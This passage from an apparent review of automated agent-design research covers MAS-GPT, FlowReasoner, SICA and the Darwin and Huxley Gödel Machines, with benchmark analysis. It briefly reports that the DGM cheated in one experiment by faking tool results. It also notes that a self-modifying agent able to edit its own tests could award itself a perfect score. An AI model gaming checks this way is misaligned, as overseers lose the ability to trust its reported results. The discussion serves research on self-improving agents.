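Here p measures how well the workflow answered, and C is the number of tokens it used. Training makes workflows with high weights more likely. Meanwhile, a language model revises the operators' prompts and structure based on the results. After training, the controller picks from a fixed set of options, and no language model does any design work.

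With GPT-4o mini, MaAS averaged 83.6 on five mathematics and coding tests, compared with 82.3 for AFlow and 77.5 for asking the model directly. On MATH, MaAS and AFlow scored almost the same (51.8 and 51.3), but MaAS cost $3.38 to train and $0.42 to run on the test questions, while AFlow cost $22.50 and $1.66. MaAS had a much larger lead on GAIA, whose questions may require browsing the web or reading files. It answered 20.7% correctly and AFlow 8.0%, which makes sense if no single workflow suits such varied questions.

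Most of the accuracy seems to come from revising the operators. Without those revisions, the MATH score dropped to 48.2. Removing the exit or the cost penalty changed the score by less than 1 point but made each question 21% or 49% more expensive, respectively. Choosing a workflow to fit the question mainly saves money, at least on a benchmark where all the questions are the same kind.

MaAS's lead over AFlow disappeared in a wider test. In *AgentSwift*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both with GPT-4o mini on seven benchmarks, including household tasks in a simulator, web shopping and travel planning. AFlow did better on four and MaAS on three. On average, AFlow scored 52.6, MaAS 51.9 and Meta Agent Search 49.6. AgentSquare, an older method whose search space includes modules for memory, planning and tool use, scored 56.3, and Li and colleagues' own system, which also has these modules,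 scored 61.8. They had reason to favour their own system, but no obvious reason to favour AgentSquare over AFlow. Agents doing long tasks probably need parts that question-answering workflows leave out.

### MAS-GPT: the program as the model's answer

In *MAS-GPT*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) eliminated the search at the time of use. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, to write a program that answers a given question. In one generation, MAS-GPT outputs a paragraph about what the question requires, then a complete Python program with a "forward" function like the ones in Meta Agent Search. The program calls a second model, the worker, to answer the question.

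To make the training pairs, Ye and colleagues first collected questions with known answers or tests, mostly in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They built a pool of more than 40 workflows by reimplementing published methods, such as debate and Self-Refine, and designing others by hand. They then ran every workflow on every question, with Llama-3-70B as the worker, and recorded which workflows produced correct answers. This took more than 450,000 runs for the 11,442 questions in the final data.

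Next, Ye and colleagues grouped similar questions and gave each group the one workflow that solved the most of them. Otherwise, near-identical questions would have been paired with quite different programs, and the model would have had little to learn from. GPT-4o then adapted the workflow to each question and wrote the paragraph that leads up to it. They kept the adapted version only if it did at least as well on that question as the original. The final 11,442 pairs contain 7,580 different programs.

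The training data therefore contain a lot of human design. People wrote or reimplemented the 40-odd workflows and supplied the functions for calling a model and running code. The prompt told GPT-4o to try not to change a workflow's structure, so most of the 7,580 programs are presumably variations on what people had made. Matching questions to those human designs also mattered more than adapting the designs. MAS-GPT scored 68.7 on MATH. The score fell to 60.3 when Ye and colleagues paired each question with a random workflow that had solved it, but only to 66.2 when they left out GPT-4o's changes.

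Ye and colleagues give an example to show that MAS-GPT can go beyond the pool. For an economics question, it wrote a program in which five calls answer, five more each improve on the answers, and a last call decides on the final answer. The program combined familiar parts in a new way. They also found that the model couldn't write effective workflows before fine-tuning, and concluded that the task requires special training. That conclusion may be too strong. By their own account, the untrained model could work out that it should write Python but not what code was needed, which a longer prompt might have explained.

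With Llama-3-70B as the worker, MAS-GPT averaged 65.5% on eight benchmarks. A single plain call to the model averaged 59.8%, and self-consistency, the best of the other methods, averaged 61.6%. Much of the lead comes from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with very large numbers, where MAS-GPT scored 62.4% and self-consistency scored 47.2%. MAS-GPT's programs can do the arithmetic in Python, and its training data included 319 GSM-Hard questions. Without this benchmark, its average lead over self-consistency falls from 3.9 points to 2.3.

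The gain is also smaller with other workers. On the five benchmarks that Ye and colleagues used for all three models, MAS-GPT beat a single call by 8.0 points with Llama-3-70B, by 2.7 with GPT-4o mini and by 1.8 with Qwen2.5-72B. Llama's results determined which workflows went into the training data, so the programs may suit Llama best. Ye and colleagues also report a 13-point gain for o1-preview, a reasoning model, on a mathematics exam, but the exam has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to four more correct answers.

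### One question, counted both ways

One of the printed examples is a physics question. Two charges of 1.50 nC are 6.20 μm apart in an electric field of 1100 N/C, and the task is to find the dipole moment. The answer is the charge times the distance, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ coulomb-metres, and doesn't depend on the field strength.

MAS-GPT's program for this question has the worker write Python code, runs the code, and has the worker turn the output into a solution. It does this twice, which takes four calls. The worker also answers the question directly in two more calls and compares the four solutions in a last one. That makes seven calls to the worker and one to MAS-GPT.

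AFlow's best workflow for MATH could take the same question, although the search that produced it used only math problems. Its Programmer step makes one model call, or up to three if the code fails. Another call writes up the result, one writes a detailed solution, two write ordinary solutions, and the Ensemble step selects the final answer.

| | AFlow's workflow for MATH | MAS-GPT |
|---|---|---|
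| Calls to write a program for this question | 0 | 1 |
| Calls while the program runs | 6 to 8 | 7 |
| Total | 6 to 8 | 8 |
| Work done in advance | About 20 edits by the designer and up to 11,900 test runs | More than 450,000 test runs, GPT-4o's rewriting and fine-tuning |

MAS-GPT writes the program in one pass, which saves work over AFlow only when a new type of question comes along. Ye and colleagues count ten designer calls "per query" for AFlow, but AFlow searches once for each type of task and then reuses the result. Both methods do far more work than a single multiplication needs. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent going through the steps in a single conversation can match workflows that use the same model throughout, at lower cost.

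Still, the example shows that a model with no loop or tools of its own can write a runnable agent in a single text completion, which matters for whether keeping a model non-agentic prevents agents. MAS-GPT took in a question and returned text once, with no tools and no feedback from running the program. That text was a working program that called a model seven times, executed code and combined the results.

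This simple agent makes its calls in a fixed order and answers one short question. It also needs a worker model and a library of functions. MAS-GPT didn't test anything when it wrote the program, but its training data came from a great deal of testing.

### Writers trained by reinforcement learning

MAS-GPT learned by imitating examples, but a model can also learn from how well its own workflows perform, through reinforcement learning. In *FlowReasoner*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 1,400 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They then had the models write workflows for coding problems, with a reward that depended mainly on passing tests and, to a lesser extent, on the workflows' complexity and variety.

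FlowReasoner writes a workflow for each question over ten rounds rather than in one pass. In each round, it runs the workflow and receives the share of tests passed. If the same tests also determine the final grade, its score reflects ten attempts with feedback from those tests.

The 14-billion version scored 81.9% over three coding benchmarks. MaAS scored 76.8%, and o1-mini, the worker inside FlowReasoner's workflows, scored 71.4% alone. But the comparison with MaAS isn't fair, because MaAS used the weaker GPT-4o mini. Gao and colleagues also tried FlowReasoner with GPT-4o mini:

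| Method, with GPT-4o mini as worker | BigCodeBench | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 59.8 | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| MaAS | 60.3 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| FlowReasoner (14 billion) | 59.8 | 94.5 | 82.3 |

With the same worker, FlowReasoner only matches AFlow and is slightly behind MaAS on all three. Reinforcement learning added only 1.6 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger. Most of FlowReasoner's ability seems to come from DeepSeek-R1's examples.

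In *From Search to Synthesis*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, MetaFlow, to write workflows in one pass. It reads descriptions of a task and of the available human-written operators, then writes one workflow for the whole task. They first trained it on thousands of workflows written by a larger model, Qwen-Max. They then used reinforcement learning, in which MetaFlow wrote several workflows for the same task and the reward for each was the share of sample problems it solved. All the workflows in a batch were tested on the same problems, so none could score higher because its problems were easier. Luo and colleagues report that MetaFlow performs about as well as the best existing methods on the tasks it trained on, and that it also works with new tasks and operators.

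*MAS-Orchestra* (2026) is another one-pass design. A trained model specifies all the sub-agents and their connections in a single decision, and ordinary software builds and runs them. Other recent systems have returned to using feedback. *E³-Orch* (2026) divides the work into milestones and plans each one after seeing the results of the last. *Workflow-R1* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to build a workflow over several turns, and *HierFlow* (2026) runs a small tree search for each part of a question while answering it.

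*OOPMAS* (2026) uses an ordinary model as the designer, with no additional training. The model writes unrestricted Python for each question, and simple checks reject programs that are invalid or never call an agent. The model then gets the error messages and tries again. When a program crashes or gives a wrong answer, the model diagnoses the fault, writes a corrected version, and saves what it learns in a library of skills for later questions. Fine-tuning is evidently no longer necessary for writing such programs, though this designer, unlike MAS-GPT, receives feedback on its mistakes.

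## A coding agent that rewrites its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Meta Agent Search and AFlow do not change the designer. But researchers can have a coding agent edit its own scaffold, because the scaffold is source code. If the edit makes the agent better at coding, its next edit to itself may be better too.

In 2024, Gödel Agent, which Ren and colleagues place in the same line of work, could already change its own code while running. But it isn't a general coding agent, and its developers tested it on reading, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In 2025, two groups tried self-modification with agents that can work on any code repository.

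### SICA: the best agent so far edits itself

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which starts as a fairly elaborate agent. It can open and overwrite files, run shell commands, and call sub-agents for coding and reasoning. A separate model checks every 30 seconds whether SICA is stuck or has strayed from the task.

In each round, a script tests the newest agent and stores its results in an archive. The best agent so far then looks through the archive, decides on an improvement and writes the next version. "Best" means the highest utility, which depends on the share of each problem solved (p), the cost in dollars (c) and the time in seconds (t):

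$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

If the agent runs for 300 seconds, the script stops it and halves U. Cost and speed together count as much as success, so an agent that gave up immediately and spent nothing would get 0.5, the same as one that solved the problem but used nearly all of the $10 and 300 seconds.

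SICA ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used o3-mini for reasoning. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%. Rounds 12 to 14 scored 44%, 27% and 53%. A score on 50 tasks can easily be off by 10 points, so some of this variation is probably chance.

The starting score was also low for the model. Robeyns and colleagues say that the five-minute limit lowered it, and that much of the early gain came from editing files faster. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote tools that changed just the relevant lines. In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the agent found little to improve. On those two tests, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, while the starting agent, which included o3-mini, averaged 76%.

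Robeyns and colleagues also found that SICA often followed a poor first suggestion, such as caching open files, with a series of variations on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine deals with this by creating new agents from weaker agents as well as stronger ones.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues released the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in May 2025, a month after SICA, and presented it at ICLR in 2026. The DGM starts from a much simpler agent than SICA does, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two tools. One runs commands in Bash, a Linux command line. The other can only view, create or overwrite whole files. The model gets a single prompt with the problem, the location of the code and a description of how to test it, and then decides which tool to use at each step.

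Each round begins when a script draws a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the starting agent.

Another model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one of the parent's failures. Its prompt contains the parent's code, the bug report for the failed task, the log of what the parent did, the parent's attempted repair, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 lists possible improvements, picks one, and describes it in the style of a GitHub issue. In the prompt, the researchers ask for an improvement that would help with any repository and give advice such as keeping tools general and avoiding loops that might never end.

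The parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, except that the repository contains its own code. It edits a copy of this code to produce the child. The parent remains in the archive unchanged.

The script tests the child on 10 SWE-bench Verified tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit code. Otherwise the child gets 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of all 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140 for a more accurate score. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it does worse than its parent.

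The SWE-bench run generated 80 children this way. A second run used Polyglot, with at most 50 tasks in the main test. In that run, o3-mini solved the exercises while Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to make the edits.

The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects: the web framework Django, the documentation generator Sphinx and the astronomy library Astropy. Django accounts for 153 of them, and the first 60 all come from Django and Sphinx. Zhang and colleagues took the group of 50 from a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified that was meant to be representative, but a scaffold that suits Django has an advantage on these tasks.

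### Choosing a parent

The script favours agents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score α, between 0 and 1, and n working children, it calculates a weight w:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{1+n}, \qquad w = s \cdot h$$

The agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

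| Score α | Working children n | s | h | Weight w | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1% |

The second agent is the most likely parent, even though it isn't the best, because the system hasn't tried to build on it yet. SICA would always choose the first agent.

A good score still greatly increases an agent's chance of being chosen as a parent. An agent that solves half the tasks is more likely to be chosen than a childless agent that solves a fifth of them, until the first agent has ten working children. Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen unless it solves every task and so has no failures left to diagnose.

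Only working children count towards n. If an agent's children keep breaking, its weight stays the same, so the script may return to it many times without getting a working child. How good the children are doesn't affect the agent's weight either.

Zhang and colleagues point to two rounds, 4 and 56, in which an ancestor of the final best agent scored lower than its parent. A search that always builds on the best agent would probably have abandoned those branches. The drops may be partly chance, though, since a score on 60 tasks can be off by more than 10 points. Even then, it would make sense to keep the lower-scoring agent, because it might not be worse than its parent.

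### Two changes in the code

Six edits produced the best agent from the SWE-bench run. They let the agent view part of a file, replace a piece of text, summarize a conversation that is too long, retry when a repair is empty or changes only test files, compare several repairs, and consider earlier attempts.

To fix the kernS bug from the first section, where SymPy reads a variable before assigning it a value, the model has to add a missing line. With the original file tool, it must write out the entire file again, and any slip elsewhere in the file may cause a new bug. The new text-replacement command, "str_replace", takes the exact text to remove and the text to put in its place. It makes the change if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If the text is missing or occurs several times, the tool leaves the file unchanged and returns an error message, so the model can try again with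 a corrected or longer passage.

This made precise edits simple and careless ones less likely. It didn't give the agent a new ability, because the agent could already have made precise edits with a Bash command.

A different agent in the same run got a more complicated tool for the same purpose. The tool kept the command for overwriting files and added lists of line edits and word replacements, along with a check that blocked edits that changed the file too much. This agent scored 23.3%, while the agent with "str_replace" scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show how much implementation details matter. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the agents probably faced different sets of tasks (the scores correspond to 14 of 60 and 81 of 200) and the better one had inherited the ability to view part of a file.

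The other major change lets the agent make up to three attempts. After each attempt, the agent checks that the repair changes some source code, runs the project's existing tests, and stores the repair with its test score. It then restores the original code and starts again. In the first version, a language model chose among the repairs. A later edit added the earlier repairs and their test results to the prompt for each new attempt, and used the model only to break ties in test score.

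Zhang and colleagues list the judge among the improvements that the DGM discovered, but the starting code already contained most of the parts. An unchanged line in their printout of the first edit imports a function named "score_tie_breaker". The edit that introduced the judge calls this function, along with existing ones for running and scoring tests. The starting agent made one attempt and used none of these functions. So the DGM's contribution was to select these human-written parts and connect them.

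The Polyglot run is somewhat better evidence of invention. Its starting code doesn't import the judge, and its best agent also makes up to three attempts. That agent uses code written during the run to count passed and failed tests, and it includes a summary of the results in the next prompt.

More attempts cost more money, and the DGM's score, unlike SICA's, doesn't include cost. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent. They didn't test the starting agent with three attempts and a simple way to choose between them, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement that change alone would have achieved.

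### Results with and without each part

The DGM raised its agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0% without anyone editing the agent by hand. OpenHands, a scaffold designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model.

On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all 225 tasks, where the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%. The best agent did worse on the full set, probably because the search had selected it for doing well on the 50. On the other 175 tasks, it scored about 29%, still twice the starting agent's score. The reported 50.0% on SWE-bench has no similar check. The tasks used to measure it also helped select the agent, so that score is probably a few points too high.

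Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent, like SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row tests the effect of self-improvement. This version keeps the archive and the usual way of choosing parents, but the starting agent edits every parent, much as a fixed designer would. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full DGM's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the improvement on each benchmark therefore didn't require an agent that gets better at editing itself.

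The archive seems to matter more. Without it, each child replaces its parent even if it is much worse, and the next edit has to start from that child. This version of the search made almost no progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. It is a rather weak baseline, however, because simply going back to the best agent raises the score to 39.7%.

The remaining gaps are more certain on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. All three runs therefore probably scored well above the 30.0% from the version that always edits the best agent, though that version seems to have been run only once. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs on SWE-bench, where the leads are 10 or 11 points.

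The full DGM also had more working agents to choose from. Of its 80 children on SWE-bench, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5%) both when the starting agent made every edit and when there was no archive. Nearly half of the full DGM's edits still produced an agent that could no longer edit code, but the higher share of working agents may be the most direct sign that the agents became better at self-modification. Better editing tools let them change their own code with less risk of breaking it.

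### Other models and other tests

To see whether the improvements depended on the model, Zhang and colleagues put different models into the first and best agents from each run:

| Test | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
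| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transfers well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gains 40.5 points over the starting agent, more than with the model used in the search. This is partly because the starting agent suited the newer model so badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in it than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the starting scaffold was evidently limiting both models, and the best agent removed that limit.

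The Polyglot agent hardly transfers to the Claude models. Its gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are each about three more exercises out of 225, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues still take these results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models. More likely, o3-mini had trouble with the starting scaffold, and the search fixed problems that the Claude models didn't have. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0%, slightly more than the search achieved with o3-mini.

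Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from each run on the other run's benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent developed for that benchmark. None of the Polyglot tasks had guided the SWE-bench run, so this is the best evidence that the DGM can find generally useful improvements. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. That is a difference of nine tasks out of 200, which is too small to be sure of any improvement.

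In another experiment, the search used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better in Python and somewhat worse in the other languages than an agent developed on all the languages. It still did much better in those other languages than the starting agent, so most of its improvement was evidently not specific to Python.

### Cost, hidden tests and the fixed outer loop

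One SWE-bench run of the DGM cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed designer and the one without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Testing probably explains most of the gap, since testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing 41 working children costs about $14,000 and testing 26 costs about $9,000, not counting the additional 140 tasks for the best ones.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. The version with a fixed designer improved quickly at first and then leveled off, which supports this, but nobody tested whether it would catch up if given another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues also note that the same number of Polyglot tasks costs only about $5 per agent, and that companies pay engineers a great deal to build competing agents by hand. The Polyglot run was far cheaper, but its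 improvements, unlike those from the more expensive run, hardly transferred to other models.

Finally, they expect the method to become cheaper as models improve and prices fall. Better models also leave less for the method to improve. OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but argue that more complex tasks will still require things a model can't provide by itself, such as external memory and parallel work.

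The agent has no access to the hidden tests while solving a task, but o1 does when it diagnoses a failure, so in principle it could have suggested changes that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and code changes, and they point out that the improvements often worked on other tests and models. The success on Polyglot supports their finding, as do the six edits behind the best SWE-bench agent, none of which mentions a particular project or bug.

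The edits may still be tailored to the benchmark in subtler ways. For example, the best agent rejects any repair that changes only test files. That makes sense on SWE-bench, where every task requires a change to the source code, but it would be wrong if a user asked the agent to write more tests. Manual inspection also remains necessary, because the DGM found a way to cheat in a separate experiment on agents making up tool results.

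The DGM edits the agent's code but not the outer loop, which chooses parents, calls o1, runs the tests and manages the archive. People wrote all of the outer loop, and the code released by Zhang and colleagues keeps it in separate files from the agent. Zhang and colleagues say they left it fixed because of their limited budget, and that a coding agent could in principle edit it like any other program. A fixed loop also has a safety advantage, since an agent that could edit its own tests could give itself a perfect score. Later systems make more of the improvement procedure editable.

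o1's role is relevant to whether a designer has to be an agent. o1 had no tools and took no further steps after its answer, yet it supplied the idea for each change and a fairly detailed plan for carrying it out. The parent, which was an agent, turned the plan into code. Some of the changes are short enough that a model could perhaps have written them in one reply, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this. They think an agent could also do the diagnosis itself, and used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models then available.

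### Better at coding, better at self-modification?

The DGM selects agents for how well they fix bugs or solve exercises, and never directly measures how well they improve themselves. Zhang and colleagues call it a "key assumption" that coding ability indicates the ability to self-improve. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, states this assumption as fact on its web page about the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which says that an agent's better performance on coding problems "means it has also gotten better at improving itself".

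There is good reason for the assumption, since self-modification is itself a coding task, and a tool that makes precise edits to Django should also make precise edits to the agent's own files. The larger share of working children in the full DGM is consistent with this. But improving an agent also requires thinking of a change worth making, and in the DGM those ideas came mostly from o1. A higher coding score for the agent doesn't improve o1's suggestions, except perhaps by giving o1 different failures to diagnose.

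The Polyglot run weakens the connection further, because the search rewarded scaffolds that helped o3-mini solve the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best scaffold solved only about three more exercises than the first one. So by the DGM's measure, the agent that did the editing had barely improved at coding by the end of the run, even though the reported score had doubled. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and propose another way to choose parents.

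## Deciding which rewritten agents to build on

Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score is a rather poor guide to how good its descendants will be. A search that favours high-scoring parents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) does, may therefore waste much of its compute on branches that produce no further improvement. Running fewer tests would reduce the compute needed but make each score noisier.

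The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), released in October 2025, starts from the DGM's agent but chooses parents and distributes tests differently. In 2026, other groups tried to learn more from each test, or to replace some or all of the tests with a model that reads the code.

### Scoring the whole line of descent

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to have when the budget runs out:

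$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here C(a) is the clade of agent a at the end of the search, and U is the share of tasks an agent solves. The expectation is over all the ways the rest of the search might go, so the value depends on the search method as well as the agent.

Nobody can observe this number in the middle of a search. HGM estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

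$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade}}$$

Suppose agents X and Y each have two children, and each of the six agents has tried 20 tasks:

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 of 20 (45%) | 4 and 5 of 20 | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Y | 7 of 20 (35%) | 11 and 12 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |

Y looks like the better parent, even though X solved 9 of 20 tasks and Y solved 7. That difference could easily be chance. Both of Y's children scored higher than Y, while both of X's scored lower than X. When each agent's results are pooled with its children's, the success rate is 50% for Y and 30% for X, and these rates are based on three times as many results as the agents' own scores.

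However, CMP depends on the best agent that a clade will produce, whereas the pooled rate used to estimate it averages over the agents already produced. One excellent child among many bad ones would leave the rate low. HGM reduces this problem by testing the more successful agents more often, which gives them more weight in the pool. HGM has no advantage for a new agent with no children, because the pooled rate is then just the agent's own score.

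### Dividing the budget between new agents and tests

The DGM tests each new child on a fixed batch of tasks, even if the child fails nine in a row. HGM separates creating agents from testing them, and each test is one agent's attempt at one task. After N tests, HGM creates a new agent if N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the archive. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800, by which point the average is roughly 15 tests per agent.

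The script chooses the parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. For each agent, it draws a random number from this distribution:

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1+s),\; \tau(1+f)\big)$$

The numbers s and f are the clade's successes and failures. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so an agent with little evidence behind it sometimes gets a high draw. The factor τ starts at 1 and grows as the budget runs down, which narrows the distributions and concentrates the search on the agents that look best. To decide which agent to test next, the script makes the same kind of draw using each agent's own successes and failures.

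If X and Y were the only candidates and τ were 1, Y would be picked about 99% of the time. If the formula used only their own results, X would be picked about three times in four. In practice, their children are candidates too, and the child that solved 12 tasks would be picked most often as the next parent.

HGM also runs many steps in parallel, and each processor starts a new step as soon as it finishes the last one. Attempts at easy tasks usually finish sooner, so an agent's earliest results contain too many successes. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then do much worse. The bias was barely visible after 50 tests, but agents get an average of 15, and many never reach 50.

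### The connection to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that a machine with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions without searching for a proof.

Their version of the Gödel machine chooses at each step whether to keep the parent or switch to its child, and it can never return to an older agent. All later agents therefore come from the clade of the agent it chooses. That agent's CMP equals the average final score that the choice leads to, so the machine should choose the agent with the higher CMP and keep the parent if there is a tie.

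The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it is tested. It also assumes a known, finite budget, of which each self-modification uses one unit and proofs use none. The machine has the full utility function from the start and needs no tests. These assumptions leave out the resources that testing uses, which are the main problem in practice. The theorem also does not establish how close the pooled success rate comes to the true CMP, so HGM itself is not guaranteed to make the right choice.

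### How well HGM predicts and performs

To check the predictions, Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the DGM and HGM, and then compared each method's guide for choosing parents with the best score among each agent's descendants. For SICA and the DGM, the guide is the agent's own score. For HGM, they left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant, since including them would have made the prediction circular. The table gives the correlations, both weighted by the number of tests behind each prediction and unweighted:

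| Benchmark | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks), weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks), unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

An agent's own score has some predictive value, but not much. HGM's pooled rate predicts better in every row, though its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. The comparison somewhat favours HGM, because the pooled rate uses results from the agent's other descendants, while the agent's own score is available before it has any descendants. Each method's figures also come from a different search, with different agents.

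All three methods started from the same agent and could use up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the agents and a small version solved the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
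| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.33% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.67% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the three final agents solved 30, 32 and 34 tasks, which is too small a difference to rank the methods. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests because its prompts had become too long for the model.

The DGM used 2.38 times as many CPU hours as HGM on SWE-bench and almost seven times as many on Polyglot. Both ran the same number of tests, so most of HGM's saving probably comes from keeping the processors busy, which a search that chose parents differently could also do.

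A later rerun had similar results. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran each method three times on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. HGM averaged 88.3% and the DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task, but HGM took 15.7 hours and the DGM took 43.2. Five of these researchers had also worked on HGM, so they had no reason to understate its lead.

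Wang and colleagues also ran a much larger search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The starting agent, which had only a Bash tool, scored 53.2% with GPT-5 mini, and the final agent scored 61.4%. They then tried the final agent on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite that aren't in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. So the improvement carried over to new tasks, where the final agent did about as well as the human design.

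With GPT-5, the agent solved 57.3% of SWE-bench Lite. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level agent design because the best officially checked entry, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 56.7%. But the two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, and the lead is only two tasks out of 300, and one out of the 207 new tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported slightly lower scores that put their agent one task behind on the new tasks. The results with GPT-5 mini are better evidence that the scaffold is as good as SWE-agent.

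### Comparing relatives to find the fault

HGM uses the archive to choose a parent, but then, like the DGM, bases each edit on a single failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept HGM's rules for choosing parents and gave the editing agent more to compare. Their system, MGM, makes three kinds of edit:

- **Clonal mutation** is the existing method, in which the agent edits itself after studying the log of one failed task.
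- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses the agent's logs from two different tasks, at least one of which it failed. A mistake that appears in both is more likely to come from the scaffold than from something peculiar to one task.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses logs from two agents in different branches that tried the same task. If one succeeded, the other studies how it did so and adapts the idea to its own code. If both failed, the agent from the better branch edits itself.

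The script chooses at random among the kinds for which it has suitable logs. When deciding what to test next, it gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed. Different branches then try the same tasks more often, which allows more comparisons without more tests.

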